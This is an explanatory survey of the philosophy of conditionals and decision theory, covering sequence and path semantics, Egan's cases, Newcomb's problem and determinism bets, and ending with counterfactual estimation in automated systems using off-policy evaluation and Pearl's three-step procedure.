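Schultheis proves that in simple sequence models, learning any ordinary fact that implies not-A leaves your credence in the conditional unchanged, which is how her Independence condition can hold for a coin you didn't flip. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two where A holds and two where it doesn't, and C holds in one world of each pair. The conditional is true in 12 of the 24 sequences. Learning that neither A nor C holds leaves six sequences, and the conditional is true in three of them, so your credence stays at one half.

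For Alice, however, the same result would be a serious fault. If she learns that she refused the mushrooms and that they were harmless, the simple model doesn't change her credence that she would have died if she had eaten them. This is because, in a sequence that starts with her refusing harmless mushrooms, the next world where she eats them may be one where they are poisonous. Schultheis can avoid this by having Alice hold fixed that they were harmless. McNamara also mentions dividing the worlds into groups and limiting which sequences are allowed. If the worlds are grouped by whether the mushrooms are poisonous, and each sequence must go through all the worlds in its first world's group before any others, Alice's credence falls to 0, as it should.

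The oracle's coin needs the same treatment. In the simple model, her statement wouldn't change your credences about an unflipped coin, since it is equally compatible with each type. If you group the worlds by type of coin, a two-headed coin always lands heads in the first world where you flip it, and a fair coin does so half the time. Conditionalising on her statement then gives 2/3 for two-headed and 1/3 for fair. If you group the die's results into even and odd, your credence would likewise start at 1/2 and rise to 1 after "even". You therefore still have to decide what to hold fixed before you can choose the right sequences.

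You may also wonder what makes one sequence the actual one. Two sequences with the same first world agree on every ordinary fact and differ only about conditionals. If a fair coin that was never flipped would have landed heads according to one sequence and tails according to the other, nothing in the physical world determines which is right. McNamara compares this to Stalnaker's view that the truth of a conditional depends on both the facts and a choice of closest world. Someone who finds these extra facts about conditionals mysterious could treat the sequences as just a way of calculating credences, but would then have less reason to say that the oracle knows something.

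### Path semantics

Goldstein and Santorio also use sequences, which they call paths, but they change the rule for updating. Path semantics starts from the same point as Stalnaker's theory, which *Path Semantics for Indicative Conditionals* describes as selecting a single possibility and checking whether the consequent is true there. In the die case, conditionalisation keeps every path that starts with an even result, including paths where 1 or 3 comes later. Goldstein and Santorio's rule, hyperconditionalization, has the same effect as conditionalising your credences in the six results and then building new paths from the results that remain. After you learn that the result is even, the only paths are the six orders of 2, 4 and 6, so the indicative is certain.

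They keep the idea that your credence in "if A, C" equals your credence in C after updating on A, and they don't need to say that the conditional changes its meaning. But they give up the assumption that the ratio formula always tells you how to update. Their rule agrees with conditionalisation for sentences without conditionals or words like "might" and "must".

Ciardelli and Ommundsen see little real disagreement between their view and Goldstein and Santorio's. On Ciardelli and Ommundsen's view, you conditionalise your credences in the ordinary facts, and hyperconditionalization calculates how this changes your credences in conditionals. But the two theories can differ over complex sentences, because Goldstein and Santorio keep the standard laws of probability for your credences at any one time. Their sequences give "if even, then 2, and if odd, then 1 or 3" a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 =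 2/9, which is much too small if the sentence really means that the die landed low.

Santorio says in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics* that path semantics, which was designed for indicatives, could in principle also cover counterfactuals. It allows "if A, C or if A, not-C" to hold in general while making "if A, not-C" incompatible with "if A, might C". This would be useful for counterfactuals, given his proof that "would" and "might" are hard to keep distinct. But an extension would also have to specify what to hold fixed and how to update on the oracle's statement.

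### Comparing the explanations

The first table compares the credences that each explanation supports. The counterfactual column holds fixed only the history before the roll.

| Explanation | Indicative after "even" | Counterfactual after "even" | Two-headed, after the oracle says "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context shift | 1 for the new claim, at most 2/3 for the old one | 5/9, if you average over the possible results | 2/3 |
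| No true or false claim | 1 | 5/9 with imaging, 1/3 with past chance | 1 if only a certain outcome would lead her to say it, 2/3 if she might say it of a fair coin |
| Sequences, with conditionalisation | 5/9 | 5/9 | 2/3, with worlds grouped by type of coin |
| Path semantics | 1 | needs an extension | needs an extension |

The explanations usually support the same credence when you know that you didn't take an action, your evidence consists of ordinary facts, and you hold the same things fixed. For example, if you know that the die landed on 4, your credence that a low roll would have been a 2 should be 1/3 on all the worked-out accounts. The accounts differ more on how to update when someone tells you that a counterfactual is true.

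| Explanation | What it keeps | What it gives up | What to do after learning something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context shift | Truth values, and conditionalisation for each claim | The idea that the same words always express the same claim | Conditionalise on the evidence, then check whether you now hold more fixed and so express a new claim |
| No true or false claim | Conditionalisation on ordinary facts, and the link between conditionals and supposition | Truth values for conditionals, and the standard way of combining them with "and" and "or" | Conditionalise on the facts, then suppose the antecedent and find your credence in the consequent |
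| Sequences, with conditionalisation | Truth values, a constant meaning, and conditionalisation even on conditionals | The idea that ordinary facts determine every conditional, and certainty about the indicative after "even" | Group the worlds by what you hold fixed, then discard every sequence that your evidence rules out |
| Path semantics | A constant meaning, and the standard laws of probability at any one time | Conditionalisation for sentences with conditionals, "might" or "must" | For an indicative, conditionalise on the facts and build new paths from the worlds that remain |

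## Which credence should guide the choice

Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot the dictator Alfred, is 74% confident that she would hit him if she shot. If she shoots, her confidence will drop to 26%, because shooting is a sign of a brain lesion that spoils people's aim. If she refrains, it will rise to 86%. All three credences are right for the evidence she has at the time, but they support different choices.

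Suppose that hitting Alfred is worth 10 to Mary, missing him is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. In the version that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, you weight the value of each result by your present credence that the act would lead to it:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) · V(A & S).

Here S stands for each possible result, such as a hit or a miss, and V(A & S) is how much you value doing A and getting S. For Mary, the expected utility of shooting is

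0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × (−10) = 4.8.

Refraining gives 0, so the formula tells her to shoot.

### Egan's argument

Egan thinks this is bad advice. Mary already knows that shooting would change her mind about her aim, yet if she follows the formula, she relies on the opinion she would then give up. In Fusco's reconstruction, the argument depends on conditionalisation. If you expect to learn something and respond to it correctly, you should regard your later credences as better informed than your present ones. Mary can work out now what her credence would be after shooting, so she should use that credence when she evaluates shooting. Richard Jeffrey similarly advised people to choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen.

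Egan's formula therefore replaces the present credence with the one you would have after the act:

U_E(A) = Σ P(A □→ S | A) · V(A & S).

For Mary, this makes shooting worth 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × (−10) = −4.8, so she should refrain. Many philosophers agree.

Refraining, however, would also change Mary's credence. She would then be 86% confident that she would have hit Alfred had she shot, and would value shooting at 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 10 = 7.2. This figure doesn't enter Egan's formula, which uses her credence after refraining only to evaluate refraining, and refraining is worth 0 however good her aim is. So whatever Mary does, she will think that the other act would have been better. Decision theorists call an act ratifiable if it still looks best once you have decided on it, so neither of Mary's acts is ratifiable.

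### Newcomb's problem

Egan accepted that causal decision theory gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Yesterday she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Your choice now can't affect what she did.

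Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes to be expected given that you perform them. Jeffrey's formula for this is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S).

If every dollar is worth the same to you, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. So the evidential theory recommends one box.

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses your present credence that the opaque box is full to evaluate both choices, because your choice wouldn't change what is in the box. If that credence is 0.5, taking only the opaque box is worth $500,000, and taking both is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. On the causal theory, taking both boxes is better whatever your credence, because the second box always adds $1,000.

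Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a thought experiment that causalists use to support this. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. Since you would make the same choice either way, you can make it without knowing what's in the box. Evidentialists reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually don't. David Lewis answered that this only shows that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally.

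In most decisions, you don't have to choose between causal and evidential decision theory. The philosopher James Joyce points out that the two differ when an act indicates an outcome it doesn't cause, for example because the act and the outcome have a common cause. In such cases, the causalist ignores what the act indicates about the outcome.

### What the collapse result does to Egan's formula

Centering implies that after you do A, your credence in A □→ S equals your earlier credence in S given A. Fusco uses this result to show that Egan's formula is Jeffrey's formula in a different notation. It therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the evidential answer, which Egan didn't want. On the standard accounts of counterfactuals, his formula can't imply that Mary should refrain without also implying that you should take one box.

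The table shows how this happens. The first three rows use a single credence to evaluate both acts, while Egan's formula uses a different credence for each.

| Credence used | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Present credence | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Credence after taking one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Credence after taking both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Egan's formula | 900,000 | 101,000 |

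Someone who has taken one box is 90% confident that it is full, but she should also think that she would have got another $1,000 by taking both. So her later credences support taking both boxes, even though they also make taking one look so valuable. Egan's formula compares the value of taking one box, given her high confidence that it is full, with the value of taking both, given the lower confidence she would have had after doing that.

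The argument for using later credences seems to have a weakness. Deferring to someone better informed makes sense when there is one such person and she can compare your options. But you have two possible later selves, with different evidence. In Newcomb's problem, both later selves would have advised you to take two boxes, but in Mary's case, each would have advised the act she didn't perform.

Egan could try to avoid the result by adopting a different causal theory. David Lewis objected to Gibbard and Harper's formula because it needs conditional excluded middle. Suppose you can toss a fair coin and will gain 10 if it lands heads and lose 2 if it lands tails. Lewis's truth conditions give both counterfactuals about the toss a credence of 0, so the formula makes tossing worth 0. With his counterfactuals about chance, it becomes

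U(A) = Σ_S Σ_p P(A □→ the chances are p) · p(S) · V(A & S).

You are certain that a toss would have a 0.5 chance of heads, so tossing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is the correct value.

Fusco's collapse result also covers these counterfactuals, so Egan's argument again leads back to the evidential formula. Fusco needs only the principle that, for each way the chances could be, the act would either produce those chances or fail to produce them. She finds this more plausible than ordinary conditional excluded middle, since different sets of chances exclude each other. Her proof does assume that each possible world has its own chances. Lewis was comfortable with that assumption, although Fusco says it is unusual in the standard Bayesian framework.

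Fusco considers two replies that a causalist could make. One is to accept that the credence Egan wanted to use is not a third option alongside P(S | A) and P(A □→ S). Egan's appeal to future credences would then be a new form of the evidentialist's argument for one-boxing, and causalists already reject that argument. But Fusco doesn't think the proof alone is a satisfying answer to Egan, because it might instead show that this way of stating causal decision theory is wrong.

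Instead of conditionalising on the act, she prefers her own alternative. It leaves Mary's credence at 0.74 after Mary shoots, so shooting would still be worth 4.8 and Mary's present and later credences would no longer conflict. But this is only because Mary ignores her evidence of the lesion.

### Unstable decisions

Causalists can instead let Mary's credences change while she deliberates. Write q for her credence that she will shoot. By the law of total probability, her credence that she would hit Alfred is

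0.26q + 0.86(1 − q) = 0.86 − 0.6q,

and the expected utility of shooting is 7.2 − 12q.

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence that she would hit | Expected utility of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −4.8 |

The figure of 4.8 applies at the start of her deliberation, when q is 0.2. Once she finds that shooting looks better, she should become more confident that she will shoot. That is evidence of the lesion, so shooting should start to look worse. If q goes above 0.6, refraining looks better, and she should become less inclined to shoot.

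In his defence of causal decision theory, Joyce (2012) holds that Mary shouldn't act on the 4.8. She loses nothing by continuing to deliberate, which gives her more evidence about her aim, so she should continue until her credences settle. In this example they settle at q = 0.6, where she is 50% confident that she would hit, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0, so she may do either. Contrary to Egan's claim, causal decision theory therefore doesn't require her to shoot. But it still allows her to, which won't satisfy people who are sure that shooting is irrational.

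In Joyce's version of the case, shooting has a utility of −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining has a utility of 0. With Mary's credences, the expected utility of shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 at first, −22 after she shoots and 8 after she refrains. Her credences settle when she is about 27% confident that she will shoot. She is therefore less inclined to shoot when the bad outcome is worse.

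This may explain part of the disagreement about the example. With Joyce's numbers, Mary would regret shooting much more than refraining. With a value of 10 for a hit and −10 for a miss, she would regret refraining more. After refraining she would rate shooting at 7.2, while after shooting she would think herself only 4.8 worse off than if she had refrained. Refraining doesn't seem so clearly right in that case.

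The difference matters for the theories designed in response to Egan. Mohajeri (2023) discusses two, Edgington's 2011 proposal and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which aim to fit the usual judgements about both Newcomb's problem and Egan's cases. Benchmark theory scores an act in each state of the world by how far its value is above or below a benchmark for that state, and weights these scores by your credences in the states given the act. If the benchmark is the average value of your options, taking both boxes scores 500 in Newcomb's problem and taking one scores −500.

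For Mary, the states are having the lesion and not having it. When a hit is worth 10 and a miss −10, shooting scores −2.4 and refraining scores −3.6, so benchmark theory recommends shooting. With Joyce's utilities, shooting scores −11 and refraining scores −4, so it recommends refraining. Kment thinks benchmark theory has counterexamples of its own.

Instability doesn't by itself make an act irrational. Gibbard and Harper discussed a man who can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. He knows that Death has reliably predicted where he will be and will be waiting for him there. If he decides to stay, he should think Aleppo is safer, and if he decides to go, he should think Damascus is. He will wish he had chosen differently either way, but he has to choose one of the two cities.

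Egan's Psychopath Button is less symmetrical. You can press a button that kills every psychopath. You would like to live in a world without them, but not if you have to die. You are confident that you aren't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing looks good until you decide to press, because that decision is evidence that you are a psychopath. According to Schwarz, a causalist can't settle on either act, since leaning toward one makes the other look better. He considers whether decision theory should recommend a state of decision or indecision, and not necessarily an act.

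*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends the causal theory in this case. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if the causal theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. The comparison is a good one because in both, your act is evidence about something it can't change, such as what the predictor put in a box or whether you have a lesion. Anyone who thinks such evidence shouldn't influence the choice of boxes has to explain why it should influence Mary's choice.

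Another view is that Mary should randomise, shooting with probability 0.6. Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace defended causal decision theory with a model of deliberation that ends in a "mixed" decision of this kind. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases their proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's similar account of deliberation, in which 0.6 is Mary's credence that she will shoot and she doesn't have to use a randomising device.

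Another causalist reply is that Egan switches between two descriptions of Mary. The causal theory's verdict on shooting applies to someone who probably doesn't have the lesion, while Egan's objection is about someone who has decided to shoot and therefore probably does. These descriptions are inconsistent, so a verdict about one isn't a counterexample to a verdict about the other.

Mary would still have a practical problem if shooting were the best act, because deciding to shoot would undermine her reason for doing it. She could carry out the decision if she updated on it by imaging. Her credence that she has the lesion would then stay at 0.2, and shooting would still be worth 4.8 when she came to pull the trigger. This is a pragmatic argument for sometimes updating by imaging instead of conditionalising, but it doesn't show that the resulting credence is well supported. If most people who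 decide to shoot have the lesion, Mary's decision is evidence that she has it.

### Should you have credences about your own acts?

Joyce's account assumes that Mary can assign a probability to her own choice while she is making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that a deliberating agent should do this. Levi argued that someone who is certain she will choose rationally, and can already predict what she will choose, has no genuine choice left to make, because deliberation requires her to treat each option as open.

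Betting gives another reason for doubt. If Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.2, she should apparently pay up to $2 for a bet that pays $10 if she shoots. But holding the bet gives her a new reason to shoot, so the price she is willing to pay may reflect what the bet would lead her to do rather than what she expected beforehand.

Joyce defends having credences about one's own acts. He thinks they differ from other credences because a decision can justify them. When Mary decides to shoot, she can reasonably become confident that she will, even if nothing in her past suggested it. People also rely on such predictions when they plan. Someone who hasn't quite decided whether to go to a party may still want to know how likely she is to go before booking a taxi.

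It is also hard to remove these credences without removing others. Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she shoots and 0.05 given that she refrains. If her present credence in the lesion is 0.2, the law of total probability requires

0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.2,

so q must be 0.2. Anyone who says that Mary has no credence about whether she will shoot must therefore deny that she has all three of the other credences. If she lacks the present credence of 0.2, she can't use it to calculate that she is 74% likely to hit Alfred, and Gibbard and Harper's formula has nothing to work with. If she lacks the conditional credences, Egan's formula can't use them to show that shooting is a bad idea. Levi and Spohn's position therefore doesn't obviously help either side.

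### Betting on what the past determines

Laws of nature are deterministic if the laws and the complete state of the world at one time together settle everything that happens at every other time. Cases involving deterministic laws challenge causal decision theory more than Mary's case does. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* begins with a bet. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they don't. If you are certain that the laws are deterministic, accepting seems to guarantee you $1, since you can accept only if the past and the laws determine that you do.

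Suppose, however, that you treat what they determine as something your choice can't change. Let p be your present credence that they determine you to accept, which is also your credence that you will accept. The expected value of accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If you think you are 20% likely to accept, accepting has an expected value of −$0.60, so you should decline. Unlike Mary's deliberation, this reasoning reinforces itself, because the more confident you become that you will decline, the lower the expected value of accepting.

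McNamara doubts that any version of causal decision theory commits you to declining a bet whose terms mention both the past and the laws. He thinks two cases from Arif Ahmed are harder to deal with.

In Betting on the Past, H is a specific claim about the state of the world long ago, and L is the claim that certain deterministic laws hold. You are almost certain of L. If L is true, you are determined to take Bet X if H is true and Bet Y if H is false. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

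| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet X | 1 | −10 |
| Bet Y | 10 | −1 |

If you take Bet X, you can be almost certain that H is true and that you will win $1. If you take Bet Y, you will almost certainly lose $1, so Bet X looks better. But you can't affect the distant past, and Bet Y pays $9 more whether H is true or false. Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends Bet Y when combined with Lewis's account of closeness, on which the past stays the same when you suppose a different choice. Adam Elga argues that causalists are under pressure to accept this recommendation, because the reasoning matches their argument for taking both boxes.

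The other case, Betting on the Laws, offers a choice between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. Since you are almost certain of L, you should clearly bet on it. Suppose L is true and you bet on it. On Lewis's account, the closest world where you bet against L has the same history until shortly before your choice, when a small violation of the actual laws leads you to choose differently. L is false in that world, so you would have won there too. In general, betting against L would win whenever betting on it would, so your credence that betting against L would win must be at least as high as your credence that betting on it would. The theory therefore allows you to bet against something you are almost certain of.

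Some causalists defend the standard theory. Fusco (2023) answers Elga by treating the laws as predictors and accounting for how your credences depend on what you decide. Joyce (2016) argues that if the facts beyond your control determine what you do, you don't really face a choice, so you should evaluate your options on the assumption that those facts don't determine what you do.

Kment gives a counterexample to the second approach. Suppose you are very confident that determinism is true, and you must choose between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If you consider only the possibility that determinism is false, you will choose the second bet to gain $1, which seems absurd.

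### McNamara's answer

McNamara blames the use of the same rule in every context to decide which worlds are closest. He argues that what you hold fixed when you suppose that you act differently depends on context. He represents the context by a question that divides up the possibilities, and you hold the answer to that question fixed. Each possible answer must be causally independent of your options and compatible with all of them.

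Without causal independence, the theory would lead to a bad choice in Joyce's example of a protection racket. A man offers to "protect" your car for $10, and people who don't pay find their windshields smashed, which costs $100 to repair. If you held fixed whether someone smashes your windshield, you would refuse to pay. You should instead hold fixed what kind of man he is.

In Betting on the Laws, you hold fixed whether L is true, so the value of each bet depends on your present credence in L, and you should bet on L. In Newcomb's problem, you hold fixed how much money is in the opaque box, which leads you to take both boxes.

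Betting on the Past raises two questions. One is whether H is true. The other is whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. You can't hold fixed the answers to both, because H and L together rule out Bet Y, and L without H rules out Bet X. McNamara therefore has you keep only the distinctions that both questions make. Here there are none, so you hold nothing fixed. On his sequence model, your credence in A □→ S then equals your credence in S given A, and his theory agrees with evidential decision theory. Bet X is worth about $1 and Bet Y about −$1.

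The same reasoning supports accepting the bet at the beginning of his paper. You can't hold fixed whether the past and the laws determine that you accept, because either answer would rule out one of your options.

McNamara's theory gives the usual answers in all these cases, but it depends heavily on which questions count as salient. In Newcomb's problem, if you held fixed the answer to whether the predictor is right, you would probably take one box. McNamara replies that holding it fixed would mean supposing the prediction had been different, which ordinary causal counterfactuals don't allow. He adds that whether the predictor is right plausibly depends on your choice, because you can make her wrong even if you are sure you won't. This is a good reason to exclude the question. It is less clear why, when two questions conflict, you should merge them and so discard information. One of the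 questions about H and L would support Bet X by itself, so someone could instead say that it is the better question.

### Kment's hybrid

Kment holds fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws. He also requires you to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In the simple bet about what the past determines, accepting is compatible with those facts only if they determine that you accept, so accepting is worth $1.

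He argues that a choice should depend on which outcomes follow from an act, given the facts the act doesn't affect, and not on whether the act would cause them. Suppose pressing a button on your desk before 8 p.m. would improve the world tomorrow. A colleague is certain to press an identical button later tonight, with the same effect. If you press yours, you will cause the improvement. But it will happen whether or not you press, so if you care only about the improvement, you have no reason to press.

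Kment's theory combines evidential and causal decision theory. Let D be the claim that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A, and let ◇A be the claim that they are compatible with your doing A. Then

U(A) = P(D | ◇A) · EV(A | D) + P(not-D | ◇A) · CV(A | not-D).

EV is the value the evidential formula assigns to the act, and CV is the value Gibbard and Harper's formula assigns. You follow the evidential theory if you are certain that the facts determine your choice, follow the causal theory if you are certain that they don't, and otherwise take a weighted average of EV and CV.

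In the version of Newcomb's problem with the 90% accurate predictor, if you are certain of D, taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. If you are certain that D is false, the values are 500,000 and 501,000. Now suppose your credence in D is 0.5, and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, whether or not D is true. If you assume that one-boxing is compatible with the facts, you rule out half of the deterministic possibilities, so P(D | ◇A) is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The credence is also 1/3 if you make the same assumption about taking both. Taking one box is then worth about 633,000, and taking both is worth about 368,000.

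On the same assumptions, you should take one box whenever your credence in D is above about 0.25%. The threshold is this low because the stakes are so unequal. On Kment's theory, then, you should take two boxes, as causalists recommend, if you are certain that nothing determines your choice, but most people who have any real doubt about this should take one.

The recommendations of Kment's theory also change abruptly. Suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts give one of your options a chance of 99.99% but don't determine which you take. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000. If you become certain that the facts do determine your choice, taking one box is better by $799,000. Kment replies that the change follows from assuming that each act is compatible with the unaffected facts. Under determinism, that assumption implies which act you will perform, and so gives you evidence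 about the box. When there is still a tiny chance of either act, it gives you no information. This explains the change, but people who find the change implausible may see it as a reason to reject the assumption.

The assumption can also lead you to bet against your own credences. In an example of Kment's, exactly one of three messages is true:

- L is true, and the past and the laws determine that you will deny L. Your credence in this is 0.6.
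- L is true, and they determine that you will assert L. Your credence in this is 0.1.
- L is false, and nothing determines what you will say. Your credence in this is 0.3.

You want only to say something true. Your credence in L is 0.7, and learning which claim you make wouldn't change it, so both the evidential formula and your present credence favour asserting L. But asserting L is compatible only with the second and third messages. Given that one of these is true, your credence in L is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Denying L is compatible only with the first and third, which gives a credence of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 that L is false. On Kment's theory, you should therefore deny a claim that you are 70% confident is true. He finds this plausible on reflection, because he thinks that when you consider asserting L, you should ignore possibilities in which you couldn't have asserted it. But many people will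 probably think you should say what you believe.

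## Automated systems that score actions they did not take

A company uses a program that applies one of two fixes, A or B, when a server crashes. On one server it tries B, and the server stays down. The engineers may want to know how often A works on servers like this one, which would help them decide which fix the program should use in future. They may also want to know whether A would have worked on this server, given that B failed.

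Researchers call both questions "counterfactual", but only the second is about what would have happened in a particular episode. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) connects this second question with reviewing clinical decisions and finding out why a system failed. To answer it, you have to update on what the program did and what followed.

### How well another action does on average

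Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from records of another, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the program chose A at random for 20% of 1,000 crashes, and A fixed 140 of those 200 servers. To estimate how often a policy of always using A would succeed, you count each of A's successes 1/0.2 = 5 times and ignore the servers that got B. The estimate is 140 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.7. In general,

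estimated value = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the situation in episode i, aᵢ the action, rᵢ the reward, b the old policy and π the new one. The old policy must sometimes have chosen every action that the new one would choose. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choices and the outcomes. If an episode has many steps, the ratios multiply, and a few episodes can end up with nearly all the weight.

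Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithm plays against itself many times. At each decision point, it values each action by averaging over the cards the opponent may hold. It weights each possibility by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to it if the player had done everything possible to reach that point, which is why the method is called counterfactual. An action's regret is its value minus the value of the current strategy. The algorithm adds up these regrets over the rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, treating negative totals as 0. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are −20, 10 and 30, it calls 25% of the time and raises 75% of the time. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's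 loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Doyle, the poker player who folded the three and five of clubs, wanted to know what would have happened with the cards that actually came, but this method would give him an average over the cards that might have come.

### Pearl's three steps

For questions about a single episode, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a procedure that uses structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each variable,

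Xᵢ = fᵢ(the direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ stands for background factors that nobody observes. All the randomness is in the background factors, so once you fix them and the action, everything else follows. Let e be what you observed, including the action and its outcome. The steps are:

1. Infer the background factors. For each way u that they might be, your new credence is your old credence in u given e, P(u | e).
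2. Change the action. Replace the equation that produced the actual action with the alternative you are considering, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Predict. Work out what follows from the new action for each u, and average:

P(A □→ C | e) = Σ P(u | e) · [1 if A and u lead to C, otherwise 0].

The first step is conditionalisation, as *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger 2022) states. You conditionalise on ordinary facts, so the objections to conditionalising on a counterfactual don't apply. The second step is a supposition, which Pearl showed is equivalent to a type of imaging. For Mary, who refrained from shooting the dictator, the procedure gives a credence of 0.86 that she would have hit him, the same as centering did.

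Rosella and Sprenger illustrate the procedure with a firing squad. A captain gives a signal with probability 0.5. Each of two soldiers fires with probability 0.9 if the captain gives the signal and 0.1 if he doesn't. The prisoner dies with probability 0.9 if both fire, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. You learn only that the prisoner died. He had a 0.82 probability of dying if the captain gave the signal and 0.18 if he didn't, so your credence that the captain gave it rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

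Suppose the first soldier hadn't fired. On their procedure, the second soldier fires with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, and the prisoner survives with probability 0.756 × 0.5 + 0.244 × 0.9, or about 0.60. But this procedure uses the death only to update your credence about the captain's signal. The death is also evidence that the second soldier fired, beyond its bearing on the signal, and conditionalising on it directly gives a credence of 0.828 that he did. If you hold his actual behaviour fixed, the probability of survival falls to about 0.57. The answer therefore depends on which chance events you treat as background factors in the first step.

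Pearl's procedure also needs a definite alternative action. "If one of the two soldiers hadn't fired" could mean that the first didn't, that the second didn't, or that neither did. Rosella and Sprenger average over these three interventions, giving more weight to those that leave the model closer to the original. The same problem arises when a program that had several alternatives to B estimates what would have happened if it hadn't done B.

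*World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, describes the same three steps. Unlike a fresh simulation, the imagined run shares the real run's inferred hidden state and differs only in the action.

Some systems can restore the original situation exactly, so they don't have to infer what another action would have done. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a language-model agent that works on tasks such as database queries and proofs. When an action fails, the agent generates up to four edited versions and runs them through the same kind of check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. If the check is deterministic, there are no hidden factors left to infer. The engineers could do the same by trying A on an exact copy of the crashed server, if they had saved one.

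### What trials leave open

Suppose they saved no copy. In large randomised trials, A fixed 70% of crashed servers and B fixed 50%. Assume that there is a fact about whether each fix would work on each server, as conditional excluded middle implies. Let x be the share of servers that only A would fix. The other shares are then:

- both fixes would work: 0.7 − x
- only B would work: 0.5 − (0.7 − x) = x − 0.2
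- neither would work: 0.5 − x

No share can be negative, so x must be between 0.2 and 0.5. Since B failed, the server is one that only A would fix or one that neither would, and these make up half of all servers. The probability that A would have worked is therefore x / 0.5, which can be anything from 0.4 to 1.

| Which fixes would work | A works wherever B does | Independent | A works wherever B fails |
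|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Only A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Probability that A would have worked, given that B failed** | **0.4** | **0.7** | **1** |

The figure of 0.4 follows from monotonicity, the assumption that A, the fix with the higher success rate, works on every server that B would repair. One could model this with a single background factor U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A works if U is at most 0.7, and B works if U is at most 0.5. Because B failed, U must be above 0.5. A would have worked if U is between 0.5 and 0.7, which has probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

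You get 0.7 if you give each fix its own background factor and assume the two factors are independent, so that B's failure is no evidence about whether A would have worked. Skyrms's Thesis also gives 0.7 if that was A's chance of working on this server. But the trial figure is an average, and A's chance may have varied from server to server.

The figure of 1 requires that B would have fixed every server that A failed to fix. This could happen if the two fixes worked on different faults and every crash had a fault that at least one of them could repair.

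More trials would make the figures of 0.7 and 0.5 more precise, but each server in a trial gets only one fix. The three models assign the same probability to every possible trial result, so conditionalising on the results can't change your credences in the models. If you consider the first two equally likely and rule out the third, your credence that A would have worked stays at 0.55 however many servers you test.

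Jin Tian and Pearl showed in 2000 that combining trials with records of choices people made for themselves can narrow the range. Suppose technicians chose A for half the servers and B for the rest, and A worked in 50% of their cases and B in 20%. Since A would fix 70% of all servers, it would have fixed 90% of those where they chose B. B failed on 80% of those servers and A would have failed on only 10%, so on at least 70% of them B failed and A would have worked. If a technician chose B and it failed, the probability that A would have worked is therefore at least 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The technicians' choices are evidence about the servers, just as Mary's choice is evidence about her brain.

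### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should do without counterfactuals of this kind. Nobody can observe what both treatments would do to the same patient at the same time, so models that fit every possible observation equally well can still lead to different conclusions, and Dawid thinks they shouldn't. He adds that someone choosing a treatment needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under each option, which experiments can supply.

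Pearl replied that counterfactuals make testable predictions when the background factors persist. For example, you can measure the current and voltage in a resistor, infer its resistance, and say what the voltage would have been with a different current. You can then change the current and check the prediction, as long as the resistance stays the same.

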